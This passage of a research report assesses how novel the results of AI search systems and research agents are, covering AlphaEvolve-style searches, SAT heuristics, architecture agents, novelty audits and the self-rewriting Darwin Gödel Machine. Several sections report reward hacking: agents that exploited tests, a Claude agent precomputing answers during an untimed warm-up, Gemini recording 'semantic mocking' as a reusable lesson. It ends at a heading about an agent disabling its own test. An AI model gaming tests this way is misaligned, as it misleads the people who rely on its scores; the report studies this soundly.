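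| VAD-CFR | Uses recent regrets to predict the next ones, subject to a consistency check | Predictive CFR+ (2021) makes similar predictions |
| VAD-CFR | Gives extra weight to new positive regrets | CFR+ and Discounted CFR also treat positive and negative regrets differently |
| VAD-CFR | Leaves early rounds out of the average strategy | CFR+ (2014) has a setting for this |
| SHOR-PSRO | Blends a regret-based mixture with one that favours the best single strategies | Both parts are standard |
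| SHOR-PSRO | Reduces the blend and a bonus for diversity as training goes on | Earlier versions of PSRO rewarded diversity, and gradual schedules are common |

The particular volatility signal, the consistency check and the way the parts fit together may be new. Gemini's training data probably included descriptions of all the precedents, so Gemini most likely recombined them and added some original details.

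The search used four small games, and the researchers tested the finished rules on fourteen others. VAD-CFR outperformed leading human-designed versions of CFR, so it was useful beyond the games used to select it. But the four test games in the main results are larger versions of the training games, such as Kuhn poker with four players instead of three. VAD-CFR is therefore a modest new component, at least for games of this kind.

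### AutoModSAT and the solvers that came before it

A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. It guesses a value, works out the consequences, and learns a new constraint whenever it reaches a contradiction. Its speed depends heavily on heuristics for choosing which variable to try next and when to restart.

*Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoModSAT, a system for improving these heuristics. The best human-written solvers were too long and tangled for a language model to edit reliably, so the researchers wrote a simpler solver with seven separate functions for the model, DeepSeek-V3, to rewrite. DeepSeek-V3 had 50 attempts on each of 11 sets of problems.

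The resulting solvers beat the default versions of Kissat and CaDiCaL, two leading human designs, by over 30% on average. They also beat tuned versions on 8 of the 11 sets. On one of the others, a number puzzle, tuned Kissat had a penalised average time of 488 seconds, compared with 2,053 for AutoModSAT. Nearly all of Kissat's gain came from turning off two steps that simplify the problem in advance. AutoModSAT could not make a similar change because those steps were outside its seven functions.

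Sun and colleagues checked whether the heuristics were new, which few studies of this kind do. They collected 60 leading solvers from competitions between 2020 and 2025, had a language model compare the heuristics with those in the solvers, and checked the apparent matches by hand. All seven functions used ideas similar to those in the solvers, but none of the implementations was identical. The researchers concluded that some of the heuristics were new.

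This is an easy standard to meet, because two programmers who implement the same idea separately will rarely write the same code. For example, one evolved function compares a fast-moving average of the complexity of newly learned constraints with a slow-moving one. If the fast average is more than 1.2 times the slow one, the solver restarts from the beginning. At lower ratios, it keeps some of its guesses. Human-designed solvers already used both the pair of averages and partial restarts. Sun and colleagues did find one element with no match, a rule that restarts sooner when an estimate of progress has barely changed.

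AutoModSAT's heuristics worked on new problems of the same type but rarely on other types. The solver evolved for cryptography solved none of the 20 problems about assigning a processor's registers, while the original solver solved about six. AutoModSAT therefore mostly found new arrangements for particular kinds of problem.

### Searches that run out of ideas

In *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers: Principle-Level Local Optima*, Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026) study why such searches stall. They distinguish a candidate program from the principle behind it. For example, one principle for calculating attention is to split the data into blocks, process them in parallel and merge the results. Changing the block size gives dozens of different programs that all use this principle.

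To measure how many principles a search is using, Ran and colleagues calculate an effective number:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_p \pi_p \ln \pi_p\Big)$$

where $\pi_p$ is the share of the best candidates that use principle $p$. If 25 of 50 candidates use one principle and 25 another, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 2. If 49 use the first and only one the second, it is about 1.1.

They looked for three signs of trouble: a result well below a known good solution, a low $N_{\text{eff}}$, and a long period of little improvement with plenty of budget left. Of 161 runs on molecule design, network analysis and GPU code, 55.3% showed all three signs, and a further 23% had a poor result and one of the other two. The runs often kept producing varied candidates, so counting different programs would not have revealed the problem.

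Making the model's output more random, combining several models and letting them search the web helped little. Of 65 molecule runs with such changes, 53.8% still showed all three signs. Telling the model about a better principle helped in only some runs, so the model could not always use a good idea it was given.

These figures depend on thresholds that the researchers chose, and the standard was demanding. For molecules, the reference was the best result from 100 earlier runs, so a single run could easily fall short. The researchers also didn't test AlphaEvolve, whose database is designed to preserve variety, though such a database can preserve only the kinds of solution that the search has already found.

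Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) seem at first to reach the opposite conclusion in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*. They compared 15 language models on eight tasks and found that the best ones made frequent small improvements while narrowing their search. Models that produced more novel solutions did no better overall, and weaker models tended to drift and then stop improving.

The two studies are consistent if refining one principle is the best way to make steady progress until further refinement yields little. Zhang and colleagues' runs lasted only about 300 candidates, while some of Ran and colleagues' lasted over 10,000. Zhang and colleagues also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. On this reading, a search that rewards immediate improvement favours refinement, and a new building block is likely to lose to a refined old one if it starts out worse.

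### Why the successes had cheap, exact evaluators

Language models often propose code that doesn't work. In one AutoModSAT test, 23% of DeepSeek-V3's code failed at the usual setting. A search can tolerate this if it can reject bad candidates automatically and try thousands more.

It also needs accurate scores, because choosing the best of many candidates favours lucky errors. If 1,000 programs are equally good and each measurement has a typical random error of one point, the winner will appear about three points better than it is, and the search would then build on a program that was only lucky. Flaws in the test are just as dangerous, since a search that tries thousands of programs is likely to find one that exploits them, as Eurisko's H59 did.

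The successful searches were well protected against both problems. A computer can verify the weights of a 4×4 multiplication method by checking 4,096 equations. The game researchers calculated each score exactly by going through every possible course of play. AutoModSAT's developers checked every solution against the original formula and used a separate proof checker to verify every claim that no solution exists.

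The scores for Google's engineering tasks were less exact, because running times vary and the data-centre simulator only approximates real use. But AlphaEvolve couldn't cause a wrong answer by changing how the kernel divided its work, or send a job to an unsuitable machine by changing the ranking. Google also tested both rules on data the search had not used, and measurements after the new scheduling rule went live confirmed the simulator's results.

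Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate each candidate, which would come to 500,000 hours for 5,000 candidates. That total is practical for Google, but 100 hours is far too little to train a large language model. AlphaEvolve would have to test a proposed replacement for attention on small models first, with the same risk that made the Lion search unreliable.

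People also chose these problems because they could score the answers automatically, so the successes are weak evidence of how language models would do elsewhere. Setting up the scoring can take a lot of expert work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), specialists using AlphaEvolve spent months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. Such work would not close the verifier gap for a concept whose uses nobody has yet imagined.

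## How much of the work of AI research agents is new

AlphaEvolve needs people to turn a problem into a starting program and a score. An AI research agent takes over more of the job. It reads papers, decides which idea to try, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the results to choose the next experiment. This gives it more room to be original, but as with AlphaEvolve, its ideas may come from the language model's training data. Someone therefore has to check whether they are new.

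### ASI-Arch and its 105 architectures

In July 2025, a team working mainly in Shanghai announced ASI-Arch, a group of language-model agents that designs attention layers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first titled their paper *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the Go program whose moves surprised professional players, and have since renamed it *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites it under the original title.

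The agents worked on linear attention. An ordinary attention layer compares each word with every earlier word, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it after each word, so twice the text needs only twice the work. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a human design whose memory is a matrix $S$:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

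The key $k_t$ acts as a label, and the value $v_t$ is the information to store under it. The term in brackets is the gap between that value and what the memory currently returns for the key, and $\beta_t$ sets how much of the gap to close. For a key of length 1, if the memory returns 2 where it should return 10 and $\beta_t$ is 0.5, it will return 6 after the update.

Each round of the search begins with a Researcher agent. It receives one of the ten best designs so far, four others for comparison, and three entries from a store of about 150 that Xu and colleagues had distilled from some 100 human papers on the subject. It proposes a change and writes the code. An Engineer agent trains a small version of the new model, and an Analyzer agent writes up what seems to have helped. The score is

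$$\text{Fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\big]$$

The first two terms are the improvements in loss and test results over the baseline, which $\sigma$ maps to the range from 0 to 1. $J$ is a language model's rating of the design's efficiency, elegance, novelty and similar qualities. Xu and colleagues intended $J$ to count for more once the first two terms level off, but this made the later search depend increasingly on a language model's subjective rating.

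ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art, which presumably means that each one beat the human-designed models in that test. They then trained five designs at 1.3 billion parameters. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

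| Model (1.3 billion parameters) | Average on 8 tests used in the search | Average on 6 new tests | Average on all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| ASI-Arch, average of five designs | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |
| ASI-Arch, best design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |

The best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, while Mamba2, a human design, beat it by 0.34. The paper emphasizes that the first gain is nearly three times the second, which makes a small difference sound large. On the six new tests, the best design gained 0.25 points.

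Differences of this size may be partly chance. Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet, finished below the original mostly because it scored 6.6 points lower on a single test of yes-or-no questions, which lowered its overall average by almost half a point. The comparison also trained every model on the same amount of text without equalizing computing time. The Engineer stops a training run only if it is more than twice as slow as the baseline, so a design can rank higher while taking considerably longer to train.

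The strongest designs send information along several paths, some for nearby words and some for distant ones, and learn gates that control how much each path contributes. In the best one, FusionGatedFIRNet, each gate works independently, so opening one path does not close another. People have used gates since the LSTM, and the update rule is still DeltaNet's. The designs are new arrangements of known parts, as the paper's own analysis suggests. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace each design idea to its source, and it attributed 51.7% of the ideas to the store of human papers, compared with 48.6% among the best 105 designs.

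ASI-Arch checks its proposals for novelty only against its own earlier proposals. This filters for ideas that are new to the system, which Boden calls P-creative, so an idea from a paper outside its store could easily pass. The principles it discovered also improved Mamba2 and two other families of models, which is better evidence of a reusable component, although ASI-Arch's own team ran that test.

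### Later architecture agents

*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the approach to training data and training algorithms. Its architecture search again starts from about 150 entries drawn from 100 human papers, and the paper reports the same gain, nearly three times Mamba2's 0.34 points.

A more recent system worked on the same problem with far fewer trials and found a clearer idea. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes Context-First DeltaNet, the best of 63 candidates. It adds a vector to the matrix memory of GDN2, a later relative of DeltaNet. Unlike the matrix, the vector contributes the same information whatever the key. For each word, the design updates the vector first, then fits the matrix to the remaining error.

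Suppose the stored value should be 10, the vector contributes 3 and the matrix 2, which leaves an error of 5. If the update raises the vector's part to 5, the matrix has an error of only 3 left to correct. This stops the matrix from using its capacity on information that every key needs. The split is familiar from statistics, where a regression line has an intercept that applies to every case and a slope term that depends on the input. Fitting one part of a model to the errors of another is also a standard technique. Using both ideas in this kind of memory may still be new, and the design is easy for others to reuse because it can be stated in a sentence. Its developers report that it beat the human-designed baselines and that the advantage held at 1.3 billion parameters, but nobody else appears to have tested it yet.

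Yu, Jiu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTreeNAD*, go further by supplying neither a starting architecture nor a list of operations. Their system grows a family tree of image networks. An Idea Agent proposes a change to a design, a Code Agent writes the new network, and the result becomes a child of the design it came from. To decide which branch to extend, the system gives each design $s$ the value

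$$V(s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_{[i]}$$

where $x_{[1]}, x_{[2]}, \ldots$ are the scores of $s$ and all its descendants, from best to worst, and $k$ is a fixed fraction of their number, rounded up.

For example, one branch might have eight designs, two scoring 0.9 and six scoring 0.3, while another has eight that all score 0.6. By ordinary average, the second branch has the higher score, 0.6 to 0.45. With $k$ set to a quarter of the designs, the first has the higher score, 0.9 to 0.6. A branch can therefore score well despite many failures if it keeps producing strong designs. The rule does not help an idea whose early versions are all weak, as may happen with a new building block.

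EvoTreeNAD's networks misclassified 2.05% of the CIFAR-10 test images, a lower error than the earlier search methods in the paper's comparison. They also beat the listed baselines on six sets of medical images. In a controlled test, searching with the family tree worked better than asking the model for designs directly or always continuing from the best child, so the search contributed something. It is harder to tell how much the architectures contributed, because in tests by Yang and colleagues, a random network from the DARTS space reached 1.85% error with enough training tricks. An error near 2% is therefore weak evidence of a good design. Although nobody wrote a list of operations for EvoTreeNAD, its language model had already learned the usual layers.

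### Three novel solutions out of 252

The architecture papers report on their own best results. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a wider sample in *Beyond Final Scores*. They gave seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 36 tasks, which ranged from fine-tuning models and speeding up GPU code to solving puzzles. Each task came with a working but poor program, a time limit of 2 to 12 hours, and an automatic test that compared the result with an expert's solution. Every model tried every task three times, for a total of 756 runs. The researchers kept the best of each three, which left 252 solutions.

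Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the solutions into eight categories, using the code changes, the agent's journal and a description of the standard technique for the task. It was told to use the label "novel approach" only if a competent practitioner would not recognise the core idea as a known technique. Skilful use of a known technique did not count, even if the result was fast. In one search-engine task, an agent built an index of which documents contain each word, then added about a dozen standard optimisations over 20 rounds, and Claude labelled the solution "stacking".

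The largest group of solutions, 111 (44.0%), stacked established techniques. Another 16 (6.3%) exploited the test, and GPT-5.5 produced half of those. People reviewed every solution that the judge had called novel and kept the label for only three (1.2%). Most of the other 122 solutions tuned settings, changed the training data or reward, swapped in one textbook algorithm, or hard-coded the result of a search.

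The three novel solutions were:

- GLM-5.2 built a comparator, a circuit that tells which of two numbers is larger, without the spare bits that such circuits often use as scratch space. It combined gates that swap two bits only when a third is 1 with a way of writing logical functions that uses only AND and exclusive-or.
- Kimi K2.7 Code had to predict the next frame of a video. Instead of generating the frame from nothing, it estimated how each part of the picture was moving, shifted the last frame accordingly and corrected what was left.
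- LongCat-2.0 had to ruin an image network's accuracy by flipping as few bits as possible. The standard method uses gradients to rank the weights. LongCat-2.0 found that a few bits in the batch-normalisation layers act as a chokepoint for the whole network.

Li and colleagues point out that none of these is a new technical primitive. Each uses familiar parts in a way that the standard approach to the task would not suggest. By the grades used in this report, they are new arrangements because each served a single task. The second may not be new even as an arrangement, because video compression has relied on motion estimates plus corrections for decades.

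The solutions that exploited the test were often more inventive. One task was to count the letter changes needed to turn one string into the other in each of a million pairs. A Claude agent worked out how the test generated its random pairs, calculated all the answers during the untimed warm-up, and looked them up once timing began. Eurisko exploited the Traveller rules in much the same way, but in the Claude agent's task the score was not the real aim.

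Such tricks can also spread. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had each model write down lessons from one task and use them on others, which gave it a small library. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained most. Its lessons were about checking constraints, verifying results and undoing failed changes, and its zero-scoring runs fell from 13 out of 57 to none. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded a trick it called "semantic mocking". On a task to speed up a hash function, it computed the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed part. Its score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the hash function ran no faster. The higher score made the lesson look worth keeping, much as Eurisko's H59 had looked.

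### When novel solutions score worse

Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, found evidence that a lack of novelty in agents' work is not simply due to an inability to think of anything unusual. They ran agents on ten past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset, and compared the agents' solutions with between 877 and 3,747 public human ones per competition. For each agent solution, a program found the most similar human entries, and GPT-5 rated how much the approach differed from them on a scale from 0 (routine) to 4 (transformational).

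| Source of the solutions | Average novelty |
|---|---|
| People, bronze medal | 0.29 |
| People, silver medal | 0.52 |
| People, gold medal | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B agents (two versions) | 0.80 and 0.84 |
| GPT-5 agents | 1.42 |
| Agents' solutions to a different competition | 2.39 |

GPT-5's solutions were almost twice as novel as those of gold medallists, but only 17 of its 80 runs reached medal level. Among people, more novel solutions tended to win better medals, but for GPT-5, a rise in novelty from one attempt to the next was practically unrelated to a rise in performance.

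In one run on a dataset of diseased cassava leaves, the agent began with a conventional method and by its fourth attempt had an approach with the top novelty rating. It used its remaining attempts to refine that approach and got the same accuracy six times in a row. It had no way of telling that the approach had reached its limit, and nothing prompted it to try another. Bhushan and colleagues looked at 92 attempts that were very novel but performed very poorly. The agent went on to refine the idea in 87% of these cases, and the typical improvement was zero.

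The last row of the table makes the novelty scores harder to interpret. Bhushan and colleagues scored solutions to one competition against the human entries for another, and these irrelevant solutions had the highest average novelty score. They take GPT-5's much lower score as a sign that it was not just straying from the task. But if a solution can score higher by suiting the task less well, part of GPT-5's lead over the medallists may come from unsuitable methods that experienced competitors knew to avoid.

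Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ArchEval*, found a similar problem in computer hardware design. They analysed 72 pieces of code that four agents wrote for processor parts such as caches and branch predictors. They counted a piece of code as novel only if it did more than combine up to three known policies and adjust their settings. Only one passed, GPT-5.5's rule for choosing what to discard from a full cache. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and a standard rule is to discard whatever has gone unused the longest. GPT-5.5's rule instead scrambled several memory addresses into a number and used it to choose almost at random, with some protection for busy parts of the cache.

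The new rule reached only 0.91 times the performance of the standard one, because it discarded the information about recent use. Discarding at random is also a textbook policy, so the rule is less original than its label suggests. The agent produced it in a version of the test without a simulator, where it had to judge designs by reasoning alone. In that version, all four agents predicted the performance of their own designs poorly, with median errors between 81% and 99%, and they usually guessed too high. With repeated simulator feedback, the agents improved many designs, but none of those in the novelty analysis was novel.

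### How far agents move from their starting point

Both studies looked at finished solutions. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, examined an earlier stage, when an agent proposes what to study. They gave agents five related papers at a time and collected 219,655 research ideas in 12 scientific fields. A text-embedding model turned each idea into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measured how different the ideas were.

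The average distance between ideas in the same research area was 0.554 for the agents and 0.599 for human papers. The agents also stayed closer to the papers they started from, at a distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited those same papers. Yet the agents were prompted for novelty, in one case for ideas "unlike anything seen before". The system given that prompt moved furthest from its starting papers, at 0.382, so the way people set up an agent makes some difference. Using a stronger model did not visibly increase variety here, since GPT-5.4's ideas were closer together than those of the four smaller models.

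The second comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. A human paper may cite an earlier one on a different subject for a minor detail, which puts it far from its source without making it original. Tang and Yang also found that agents' ideas covered fewer of the following year's popular topics (28.5% compared with 36.5%). That measures how well ideas match what people went on to study, so a truly unexpected idea would score badly. The finding about breadth has neither problem and is the most convincing of the three, although the gap is only 7.5%.

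Original ideas may remain rare even when the search rewards diversity and novelty. Li and colleagues cite *Heuresis* (Antoniades, Nathani and colleagues, 2026), a study of search strategies for research agents, as evidence of this. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes one long run in which the agent kept building on its current best design and became more cautious after failures. It suggests requiring the agent, every few experiments, to try a mechanism it has not used before, however unlikely it is to work. This proposal is based on only one run and has not yet been tested.

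Agents have a practical reason to produce little variety. *FML-bench* (2026) compared agents' strategies on 18 machine-learning tasks and found no significant link between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final score. Refining the best solution so far tended to work better where improvements were plentiful, and searching more widely tended to work better where they were scarce. Avoiding original ideas is therefore a sound way for an agent to get a high score in a few hours on a task with plenty of easy gains.

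### How reliable the novelty audits are

The audits differ in who decided what was new and what they compared it with.

| Audit | Judge of novelty | Standard of comparison | Human results judged in the same way | What the agents had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, with people reviewing its "novel" labels | The usual technique for each task | None | Raise a score |
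| Bhushan and colleagues | GPT-5 | Public Kaggle solutions | Medal winners | Raise a score |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B | Known hardware policies | None | Beat a baseline |
| Tang and Yang | Distances between texts | The starting papers and each other | Papers in the same areas | Propose new ideas |

A judge that does not search the literature can be badly wrong about novelty. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), about a Google system that proposes scientific hypotheses, tested the system's novelty reviewer on ideas that were already available online. Without web search, the reviewer gave them an average score of 6.14, which meant "very likely novel". With search, the average dropped to 2.38, or "trivially modified". The GPT-5 judge in *Can LLM Agents Discover?* saw only Kaggle entries, so a method from a ten-year-old paper that no competitor had tried could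 get a high rating. The paper's main result is therefore that GPT-5 departs from the habits of Kaggle competitors, which is a much weaker claim than saying its methods are historically new.

Bhushan and colleagues compared their judge's ratings of 300 attempts with human ratings, and the two correlated well (0.73). But these ratings covered only whether an attempt differed from the agent's own earlier ones, and nobody repeated the check for the comparison with human solutions. The medal winners are also an unusual baseline because they submitted their entries after the competition had ended, when they could draw on everyone's public solutions and had good reason to reuse what had worked.

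The figure of three in 252 has the opposite bias. Li and colleagues told their judge to reject the label "novel" whenever it was uncertain. People reviewed only the solutions it had called novel, so they could correct its false positives but would not have seen any novel solutions it had missed. Keeping only the best of three runs may have hidden other cases, since a new idea that scored slightly below a conventional solution would have been discarded before review. The true share is probably higher than 1.2%, but there is no evidence that it is large.

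Li and colleagues left worked examples of novel solutions out of the judge's instructions so that the judge would not simply look for matches. But their definition of a novel reframing included turning a bit-flipping attack into a search for the weight whose loss makes the network collapse. LongCat-2.0 did something very close to this, so the instructions nearly described one of the three successes to the judge in advance.

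The most serious gap is the lack of a human baseline. An engineer with eight hours to speed up a program would also use known techniques, and nobody knows how often one would come up with something new. Li and colleagues could have had the judge grade the 36 expert solutions, but the sample would have been small. If 1.2% of expert solutions were novel, there would be a 65% chance that none of the 36 was. People also normally produce little that is new when the task rewards a score. On Kaggle, where a human comparison exists, even gold medallists averaged less than 1 on a novelty scale that goes up to 4.

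Kirgis and colleagues (2026) avoided several of these problems in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the answers could not have been in the model's training data, and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments, and wrote literature reviews that impressed the authors. But the agents did not answer either question in substance, and the authors rejected both results.

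The agents found some minor results that the authors considered relevant. One question concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers starts to behave badly in general. The agent found that training on just the style of such answers did not have this effect. The agents' main weakness was settling on an unpromising approach too early, which the other studies also describe. Kirgis and colleagues had seen this in pilot runs, so they required an agent to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second agent judged that it had explored enough, but the problem persisted. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but the judges knew the subject better than any language model grading with a rubric.

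### Results in mathematics

All of these audits tested models released before September 2026, and newer results in mathematics suggest otherwise. Bhushan and colleagues mention that OpenAI reported in August 2026 that an internal model had made substantial progress on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model that is not yet public (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

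Correct solutions to open problems settle some of the doubts that affect the audits, because the model cannot have copied an answer that no one had published, and Lean checks proofs without relying on anyone's taste. These results are therefore much stronger evidence of historical novelty than a rating from GPT-5. They also fit the pattern of AlphaEvolve's successes, because a proof checker is exact and takes little compute. Tang and Yang's data contain a faint parallel, since mathematics was the only one of their 12 fields in which the agents' ideas were not more concentrated than human papers.

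But Lean checks whether a proof is correct, and a correct proof of a new theorem may use only known methods in an order nobody had tried. That would be a new arrangement in this report's terms, however important the theorem. A new component would be a definition or technique that other mathematicians then use in their own proofs. They will need time to read the 722 manuscripts and find out whether any of them contains one.

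## The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would change its own code only after finding a formal proof that the change would help. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) of 2025 also rewrites its own code, but it tests its changes instead of requiring a proof.

### Changes that need a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes software with two parts. One part acts in the world and collects rewards, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts with axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the software itself and the goal, which is usually to maximise expected future reward:

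$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s, Env\Big]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the end of the machine's life, and $s$ and $Env$ are the states of the machine and its environment.

The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now gives a higher $u$ than leaving the code alone, which includes the chance of finding something better later. Suppose a rewrite would bring in 100 points over the machine's life, but the expected total without it is 120 because the machine would soon find a better rewrite. The searcher could not prove that switching now is better, so it would keep searching. Schmidhuber can therefore show that any change the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and goal. The new program may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

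Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits such a machine even in principle. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some real improvements. The practical limit is worse, because the machine can use only the improvements it can prove in the time it has. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a program that runs on a language model. Depending on how the model was trained, the tool may help in one setup and confuse the model in another, and nobody has axioms from which to prove which will happen.

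### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The DGM starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The first agent is deliberately simple. It can run commands, and it has an editor that can only display or overwrite whole files. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
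3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on coding tasks, starting with ten and adding more if it does well. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The chance of picking agent $i$ as a parent depends on its score $\alpha_i$ and on how many working children $n_i$ it already has:

$$p_i \;\propto\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

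An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An agent that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick the weaker agent. The archive also keeps children that score below their parents. Two of these lower-scoring children are ancestors of the best agent in the main run.

### Results and ablations

Zhang and colleagues tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks used for testing, up from 20%. Its score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. The full-benchmark result is the fairer one, because the search selected the best agent by its score on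 the 50 tasks.

In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. The 50% score is therefore hard to interpret by itself. The gain is less affected, because the first and last agents used the same model and faced the same tests, and the score on Polyglot also more than doubled.

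Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The third row tests self-improvement by having the original agent make every edit, so that better editors never take over. The system still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench, and self-modification added the other 11. There is more direct evidence for self-improvement in the share of children that could still edit code, which was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% when the original agent made every edit. The archive mattered even more, since the Polyglot score did not improve without it.

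The versions in these comparisons ran for the same number of iterations but on different budgets. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around \$22,000, while the versions without self-modification or without an archive cost about \$10,000 each. Some of the 11 points may therefore come from extra computation. Three Polyglot runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the ten-point gap there.

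### Transfer to other models and languages

The changes affect only the code around the language model, so Zhang and colleagues could move the best agents to other models and benchmarks.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
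| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench agent's results reasonably support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the improvements generalise across models, but the gains in the last two rows are little more than a point, or two or three tasks. The Polyglot search used o3-mini to solve the tasks, and much of what it found may have made up for weaknesses that the Claude models did not have. Transfer between programming languages worked better. An agent evolved only on Python tasks did about as well on the other languages as one evolved on all of them.

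### What the DGM changed in itself

Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, summarise the main changes without rerunning the system. Nearly all have close human precedents.

| Change | Precedent | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| View selected lines of a file | Ordinary text editors | Rediscovery |
| Replace one exact passage instead of the whole file | An editing tool that Anthropic released in October 2024 | Rediscovery |
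| Summarise the conversation when it gets too long | Common practice in chat programs | Rediscovery |
| Write several solutions and have a model choose the best | Sampling many answers and ranking them | Rediscovery |
| Take earlier attempts into account in the next one | Self-reflection methods from 2023 | Rediscovery |
| Reject a solution that is empty or changes only the tests, then try again | Routine software checks, fitted to this agent's mistakes | New arrangement |

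Even "rediscovery" may overstate what the DGM did, because the language models' training data probably described all of these techniques. Anthropic released its editing tool together with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the DGM used for its edits. One of the DGM's most productive steps may therefore have been to give the model back a kind of tool it could already use.

The search still had to find versions that worked. Two attempts at finer editing scored 23.3% and 40.5% on SWE-bench. One design had separate modes for editing by line and by token. The other replaced a passage of text, but made no edit if the passage appeared more than once. Many later agents descended from this simpler design.

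None of the changes is a new component, but together they altered the system's own library. A child agent uses its new editor both on programming tasks and to edit itself. The higher share of working child agents suggests that the better tools made later changes easier, a modest form of recursive self-improvement.

### What stayed fixed

The language model's weights never changed. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent could in principle rewrite the script that trains its model, but they left this for future work because of the computation it would take. The agents also could not change the benchmarks, the scoring, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The optimisers that trained one another had similar limits.

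People also wrote the instructions for o1, which included a lot of advice, such as keeping tools general and not forcing the agent to use a particular tool. For SWE-bench, o1 saw the hidden tests for the task that the parent agent had failed. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of solutions tailored to those tests. The transfer results support this finding, since memorised answers to Python problems would not help on Polyglot.

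### An agent that disabled its own test

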